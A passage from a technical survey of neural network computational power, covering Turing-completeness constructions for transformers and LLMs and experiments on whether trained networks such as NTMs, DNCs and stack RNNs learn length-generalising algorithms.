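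Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. As with recurrent networks, being universal adds little to being Turing complete. The advantage of their construction is speed, since it needs on the order of $t \log t$ tokens for $t$ machine steps.

Hongjian Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced hard attention with softmax. Softmax cannot put all the weight on one position, but it gives every position exactly the same weight when all the scores are equal, which is enough for counting. The model simulates a counter machine by writing a token for each operation and using attention to compare the number of tokens that add one to a counter with the number that subtract one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that softmax transformers need logarithmic precision. The generated text can be extremely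 long, however, because counter machines are very slow.

### A fixed number of bits

All of these transformers need more precise numbers or longer vectors for longer computations. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps both fixed. Its transformer simulates a Post machine, a finite automaton that passes its tape through a queue, as in the DNC construction. The queue is the context window, the recent text that the model can attend to. Each token contains a symbol and a state, and the window holds $s$ tokens if the machine uses $s$ tape cells.

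1. The oldest token in the window has the position value 2, the newest has 1, and all others have 0. Hard attention therefore selects the oldest token.
2. The transformer takes the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest.
3. The feed-forward network looks up the transition and writes the new symbol and state as the next token. The oldest token drops out of the window.

If the input is shorter than the window, no token has the value 2 at first, so attention selects the newest token instead. The transformer detects this case and writes blanks until the window is full. One layer with one attention head is enough. If the state takes $c$ bits, each vector has $c + 8$ entries, so a machine with 64 states needs vectors with 14 entries.

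Li and Wang's transformer can write on the order of $s$ tokens for each step of the Turing machine. If the machine takes a million steps on 1,000 cells, then, ignoring constant factors, their transformer writes a billion tokens with a window of 1,000, while Merrill and Sabharwal's writes a million tokens but needs a window of a million. Li and Wang leave open whether a transformer could simulate the machine with a short window and a number of tokens proportional to $t$.

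Li and Wang also prove the converse. A Turing machine can simulate their transformer by storing the window's tokens. Fixed-size transformers with a window proportional to $s$ therefore solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in space proportional to $s$, if $s$ is at least the input length.

The weights stay the same for every input, but the positional encoding changes with $s$ because it has to mark the oldest token in the window. As with the assembly model, a program would have to guess a size and start again with a larger one if the machine ran out of cells. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single finite-precision transformer is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. This is consistent with Li and Wang's theorem, because Qiao and colleagues do not allow the transformer to change with the length of the computation.

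### Looped transformers

A transformer can also run in a loop without writing tokens, by taking its output vectors as its next input. Angeliki Giannou and colleagues (2023) built a looped transformer that works like a simple computer, with the program, data and working memory all in its input. The input does not grow during a run, so a computation that needs more memory must start with a longer input.

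*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a looped transformer that avoids this by adding one blank position after every round, much as an NTM could gain one memory row per cycle. The weights have fixed precision, and attention distinguishes positions only within a fixed distance, so the positional encoding does not depend on the length of the computation. But the activations are exact rational numbers, so the model as a whole does not have fixed precision.

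This table compares the constructions for an input of $n$ symbols, $t$ machine steps and $s$ tape cells. The figures are orders of magnitude and combine those that Bates and Cui and colleagues list with the details above.

| Construction | What grows besides the context | Tokens per machine step | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Precision, with $\log t$ | 1 | $n + t$ |
| Wei, Chen and Ma | Vectors and layers, with $\log t$ | 1 | $n + t$ |
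| Merrill and Sabharwal | Precision, with $\log t$ | 1 | $n + t$ |
| Qiu and colleagues | Precision, with the logarithm of the text length | $\log t$ | The prompt and $n + t \log t$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | Precision, with the logarithm of the text length | 1 per step of the counter machine | The whole text |
| Li and Wang | Nothing, but the positional encoding changes | $s$ | $s$ |
| Giannou and colleagues | Precision, with $\log n$ | None | $n$, including working memory |
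| *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* | Digits of the activations | None | $n$ plus one position per round |

### A computer-checked theorem

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, proved a theorem about Turing completeness in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that for every Turing machine $M$ there are transformer weights $W$ such that, for all tapes $\tau$ and all step counts $t$,

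$$\text{transformerAgent}(W, \text{encode}(M, \tau), t) = \text{encode}(M.\text{run}(\tau, t)).$$

If the transformer is given an encoding of the machine and its tape and runs in a loop for $t$ rounds, the result encodes the machine's configuration after $t$ steps. The weights may depend on the machine but not on the tape or the number of steps, so the theorem gives one network per machine. In the proof, attention looks up information, the feed-forward network evaluates a Boolean circuit for one machine step, and the loop repeats both operations.

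The formula doesn't include precision, context length or halting. The theorem establishes full Turing completeness if the Lean definition of a tape allows any length, but it covers only space-bounded machines if that definition fixes the number of cells.

### A language model with an outside memory

The proofs described so far construct transformers by choosing their weights. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses an existing language model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, without changing its weights. The model simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods had found.

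The tape is in an associative memory, a table of names and values outside the model. Each cell has its number as its name, and another entry holds the position of the head. There is also a prompt for each of the machine's 15 states. A short program connects the model to the memory and repeats this cycle:

1. The program fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
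2. The model reads a few worked examples and an if-then rule, then writes out the result of the rule.
3. The program carries out the model's instructions. It changes the symbol, adds or subtracts one from the head position, and selects the prompt for the next state.

For example, suppose the machine is in state C and the head is on cell 42, which holds a 1. The prompt gives "write 0, move left, go to G" as the result, but adds that if 1 equals 1, the result is "write 0, move left, go to E". The model should output the second result. The program then writes 0 in cell 42, moves the head to cell 41 and fetches the prompt for state E.

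There are only 29 prompts, two for each of 14 states and one for the remaining state, which does the same thing whichever symbol it reads. Schuurmans checked that the model responds correctly to each. If it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the simulation is correct for any number of steps, by induction.

The model's input never includes the head position or any other cell of the tape, and its output only selects one of two results. The program finds the right cell and does the arithmetic. Schuurmans limited the program to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so that it could not be universal by itself. But Schuurmans and two colleagues later wrote that this outside processing weakened the result, because it does some of the computation in place of the language model.

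### A language model that appends to a long string

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the associative memory and the program that interpreted the model's output. They used a different way of generating text, in which the model reads a window of the first few symbols of a long string and adds its answer to the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol. For example, if the string is a b c d and the model answers x to the two-symbol window a b, the remaining string is b c d x.

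This procedure is equivalent to a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, a Lag system uses a list of rules to choose what to append based on how the string begins, then deletes the first symbol. The string works as a queue, much like the window in Li and Wang's proof. Its symbols must also encode the machine's state, which isn't stored separately.

Schuurmans and colleagues converted the same universal machine with 15 states into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which depends on only two symbols. They wrote a single system prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google language model, and checked that the model applied every rule correctly. The model always output its most probable next token, so that its answers would not depend on chance.

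Some rules append two symbols instead of one. Otherwise the string could never grow, and the system could simulate only machines whose tape is no longer than the input.

The check is complete only if the model gives the same answers in every later run. If it made one random error per million answers on average, a computation with a million answers would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one error, and a single wrong symbol can ruin everything that follows.

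### What the surrounding program contributes

Although the 2024 system has no associative memory, something outside the model still has to store the long string, show the model two symbols at a time and append its answers. Cui and colleagues call this context management and argue that it affects the power of a language model more than the transformer does. They consider a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed window, combined with different ways of handling longer texts:

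| What the program does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a short summary when the window is full | At most a finite automaton |
| Slides the window forward and appends one token at the end | A Turing machine with space proportional to the input length |
| Slides the window forward and appends one or two tokens at the end | Turing complete |
| Lets the model read from and write to an unlimited memory | Turing complete |

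Long conversations are commonly continued from a summary, and coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex have a command for this. If the summary is the only memory of earlier text, it has to fit into a window of fixed size, which allows only finitely many states. A coding assistant that can also save files does not have this limit. Cui and colleagues point out that if the assistant can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete regardless of which transformer it uses.

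The model's own task in these simulations is small. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a window of two tokens can implement any table that assigns one token to every pair of tokens. A conventional lookup table with 2,027 entries could replace Gemini, and the Lag system would still be universal. In the talk *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) said that repeated generation supports universal computation even without pre-training.

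## Whether training finds these computations

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, and in most of them a person or a program calculates those weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on examples. Even if an architecture is Turing complete, training may never reach the weights in the proof.

Researchers usually test for this by training a network on short inputs and checking whether it also works on longer ones, which is called length generalisation. A network can do well at the training lengths with a method that works only at those lengths, such as reserving part of its activations for each position. A Turing machine instead uses the same transition table for every input length.

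### Copying with a neural Turing machine

Graves and colleagues trained NTMs to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. There are about $10^{48}$ sequences of length 20, so the network could not memorise them. An LSTM also learned to copy almost perfectly up to length 20, but its accuracy fell quickly on longer sequences.

The NTM copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it got a few more bits wrong and made one larger error, outputting one vector twice, so every later vector came one place late. The memory had only 128 rows, so on longer sequences the head would have wrapped around and overwritten the beginning of the sequence.

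Graves and colleagues used the movements of the heads to reconstruct what the network had learned. It wrote each vector to a row and moved the head forward by one. At the end of the input, it used content-based addressing to jump back to the first row, then read the rows in order.

A second task was to copy a sequence a given number of times and then output an end marker. In training, both the sequence length and the number of repetitions went up to ten. The NTM copied longer sequences almost perfectly. When given a higher number of repetitions, it kept repeating the sequence but miscounted, outputting the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. The input gave the number of repetitions as the size of a single signal, which may be why the counting did not generalise.

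Training sometimes led the NTM to methods its designers had not expected. In one task it read a list of items, each made of three vectors, and had to output the item that followed a given one. The NTM wrote a compressed summary of each item into the memory row after it. To answer, it computed the same summary for the given item, looked up the matching row and moved forward by one. Training lists had at most six items, but one version of the NTM was nearly perfect on lists of twelve.

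### Questions, maps and blocks

The DNC experiments were more varied, but not all of them tested length. For bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions, Graves and colleagues trained each network on 20 types of question at once. In a typical story, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. The best of 20 DNCs got 3.8 per cent of the answers wrong on average and failed on two types, with more than 5 per cent errors counting as failure. The best earlier network trained on all types together had 7.5 per cent errors and failed on six.

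In the graph experiments, the DNC first read a list of connections in random order and then a question. It trained on random graphs. Graves and colleagues then tested it, without further training, on part of the London Underground map and on an invented family tree:

| Task | Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a route, given the starting station and the lines to take | Seven steps on the Underground | 98.8% |
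| Find a shortest route between two stations | Four steps on the Underground | 55.3% |
| Find a relative, such as a maternal great-uncle | Four steps in the family tree | 81.8% |

The 55.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the surrounding program let the network choose only among connections that left the current station.

On the route-following task, the DNC stored each connection in its own memory row and looked up the next one by station and line. With more rows it could handle larger graphs, which suggests that its method did not depend on the size of the memory. The best LSTM reached only 37 per cent accuracy on the first and easiest lesson of this task after almost two million examples.

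The block puzzle used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. The board had three columns and up to six numbered blocks. The DNC read several goals, each a list of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and then a letter indicating which goal to achieve. It completed the series of lessons, but the LSTM did not. Just after the DNC had stored a goal, a simple classifier could predict its first move from the memory contents with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent from move frequencies alone. The DNC had therefore often chosen its first move well before it could act.

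Except on bAbI, these results depended on a curriculum of gradually harder lessons. In several tasks, one example in ten came from earlier lessons, because networks could otherwise get worse at what they had already learned.

### Why a hard push or pop resists training

A hard push or pop, like a threshold neuron, gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Suppose a network pushes a symbol whenever some score is above 0.5, and the score is now 0.3. Raising it to 0.31 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, even if a push would have made the answer correct. The behaviour jumps at 0.5, so the gradient does not exist there.

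The most common substitute is a partial operation. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used weighted averages of pushing and popping. A slightly higher probability of pushing then changes every stored value slightly, and gradient descent can tell whether the change helps. They trained networks to predict the symbols of counting languages with $n$ below 20, and tested them up to $n = 60$. The table gives the percentage of values of $n$ for which each network predicted the sequence correctly:

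| Language | Simple recurrent | LSTM | With stacks | With stacks, rounded in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 23.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^n c^n d^n$ | 13.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^{2n}$ | 23.3 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^n b^m c^{n+m}$ | 33.3 | 100 | 43.3 | 100 |

Any result above 33.3 per cent requires success at lengths outside the training range. In the last language, the network had learned the right sequence of operations but used partial pushes and pops, and the small errors from these accumulated. Rounding to whole pushes and pops removed the errors. The LSTM's results are also good, since these languages need only counters, and Joulin and Mikolov expected better settings to bring it to 100 per cent on all five.

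For $a^n b^{2n}$, one network used two stacks much as a programmer might have. It pushed a symbol onto the first stack for each a and popped one for each b. While the first stack emptied, the network pushed a special value onto the second stack, followed by more symbols. It then popped these symbols for the remaining b's, and the special value's return to the top of the stack marked the end of the string.

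Joulin and Mikolov's networks also learned to add binary numbers longer than those in training, but not in every run. For harder tasks, gradient descent alone often failed, so Joulin and Mikolov restarted it from new random weights until a run succeeded.

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues objected in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (2015) that averaging mixes the levels of the stack and compresses its contents, which gives up the advantage of an unbounded memory. In their design, stored values stay fixed and only the amount of each value on the stack changes. They trained networks on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols, with tasks such as copying a sequence, reversing it and reordering simple sentences. Their networks often generalised perfectly to longer sequences, and the one with a double-ended queue was the most consistent. LSTMs learned some of the tasks at the training lengths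 but did not reliably generalise.

Other substitutes keep the choice discrete. In reinforcement learning, a network can choose a memory operation at random and learn from rewards, which needs no gradient through the operation. Networks have learned to operate ordinary, discrete memories this way. Training can also ignore the abrupt changes that discrete choices cause. The DNC sorts its memory rows by usage, and its behaviour can jump when two rows swap places. Graves and colleagues left these jumps out of the gradient and saw no sign that this affected learning.

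### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

The early experiments used different tasks and training methods, so their results are hard to compare. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks under the same conditions. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the machine needed to recognise them. Context-free languages, one level above the regular languages, need a stack. Context-sensitive languages, the next level, need a tape whose length is limited by the length of the input. The top level needs an unlimited tape.

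The networks trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and were then given inputs of 41 to 500. The score is the average percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten runs, and Delétang and colleagues count 90 per cent as success. These are eight of the tasks:

| Task | Level | Recurrent | With a stack | With a tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
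| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Solve an equation | Context-free | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 25.7 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
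| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The tape network succeeded on 11 of the 15 tasks, the stack network on 7, the LSTM on 5, the simple recurrent network on 4 and the transformer on 2. Memory helped where its structure matched the task. A stack returns symbols in reverse order, so it suits reversal and nested brackets but not duplication, on which the tape network succeeded. Sorting needs only a count of each symbol, which explains the LSTM's high score on that task.

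The tape did not help with multiplication. The usual method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length, and these networks made too few updates to carry it out.

The transformers failed even on parity. Delétang and colleagues tried five positional encodings, and they suspect the transformers fail because longer inputs produce position values that did not occur in training. On string reversal, first-layer activations looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. More training data did not help. But these transformers had to answer without writing intermediate steps, so the experiment does not test the constructions that use generated text as a tape.

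Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that the Chomsky hierarchy concerns accepting or rejecting strings, whereas most of these tasks turn one string into another. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to recognise 18 languages. To keep the task from being too easy, they made half of the proposed negative examples by changing a few symbols in a valid string. The only non-regular language on which any of the three designs generalised perfectly was Majority, the set of strings in which a given symbol is in the majority.

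Recognition also gives gradient descent little information, since each string provides only one yes-or-no answer. Butoi and colleagues added other training objectives, such as predicting the next symbol, but none helped in every case. They did not test networks with stacks or tapes. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) had reported that such networks can learn to recognise some languages of nested brackets that require a stack.

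### Evidence for an algorithm, but not proof

Success at more than ten times the training length is strong evidence that a network has learned a general method. A method tied to particular positions would fail at length 41, and no table could list all the strings of 500 symbols. Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of some of their networks and found that, on arithmetic with brackets, the stack network stored its intermediate result at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one, as a correct algorithm would.

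But every test stops at some length. A network with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal error at each step would process 95 per cent of inputs of length 500 correctly, but only about 1 in 22,000 inputs of length 100,000. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with length on some tasks that they count as solved, which they attribute to an accumulation of small numerical errors. They say they cannot claim that a network works at every length without extracting the automaton it has learned.

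Failure proves little as well, because suitable weights may exist that training did not find. Nam and Seo provide a striking example with their tape network, whose heads can move left or right or jump to a position by key. A Turing machine needs no jumps. They trained several networks on numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on 14 to 16 digits, where an answer counts only if every digit is right:

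| Network | Palindromes | Fibonacci numbers | Removing zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM with attention | 100% | 0.0% | 63.6% |
| DNC | 100% | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Tape network | 100% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Tape network without jumps | 100% | 1.1% | 100% |

Without jumps, the tape network could still represent a method for adding numbers, which the Fibonacci task requires. But training did not find one, and the network got only 40.4 per cent of the answers right even at lengths seen in training. An operation can therefore make a large difference to what a machine learns even if it adds nothing to what the machine can compute in principle.

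### Learning instructions exactly

Some recent work tries to prove that training succeeds, instead of testing it on longer and longer inputs. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes two partial results from 2025. For particular graph networks and specially designed training data, a low enough error guarantees that the network implements the intended algorithm on arbitrarily large graphs of a suitable kind. However, these results do not show that gradient descent reaches such a low error.

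The January 2026 paper itself does give a guarantee for training. In a graph neural network, every node of a graph runs the same small network and exchanges messages with its neighbours. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train this small network on single instructions, not on the inputs and final answers of an algorithm. Each instruction says what a node should output when a certain group of its bits has certain values. For example, two connected nodes can find out whether both hold a 1 as follows:

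1. Each node copies its bit into its own slot of the message.
2. The nodes exchange messages and add up what they receive. The bits do not mix, because each node uses a different slot.
3. Each node checks whether both slots contain a 1 and stores the answer.

After training, the method averages the predictions of many copies of the small network that differ only in their random starting weights. A step function then turns every output into exactly 0 or 1, so small errors cannot accumulate from one round to the next. The step function is not used during training, so it does not block the gradient.

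The theorem covers any algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages, as long as every node has limited memory. With a large enough set of copies, the trained system executes the algorithm without a single error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The small networks have infinitely wide layers. In this limit, a theory called the neural tangent kernel predicts the average result of training.
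- No node has more than a fixed number of neighbours.
- Numbers have a fixed number of bits. If an algorithm needs a different label for every node, $l$ bits limit the graph to about $2^l$ nodes.
- The training set contains the instructions of the algorithm, in a special encoding that keeps them from interfering with one another.

The last assumption matters most because it requires someone to already know the algorithm and write it down. The theorem is therefore about learning to execute a known program reliably. Joulin and Mikolov's networks, by contrast, had to find a method from examples, with no guarantee that they would succeed.

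Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues tested only message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on until it has reached the whole graph, because the other algorithms needed too much computing power. By their calculations, even flooding needs thousands of copies when messages have fewer than ten bits or nodes have fewer than ten neighbours. In tests on all trees with seven nodes, however, accuracy rose to 100 per cent with far fewer copies.

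A Turing machine's tape also fits this framework. Each node in a chain can hold the symbol of one cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. A repeating pattern of labels distinguishes left from right. Each node has only finitely many possible bit patterns, and if the trained copies together give the right output for all of them, they run the machine correctly on a chain of any length. As with growing stacks, a program outside the network would have to add new nodes whenever the head approached the end of the chain.
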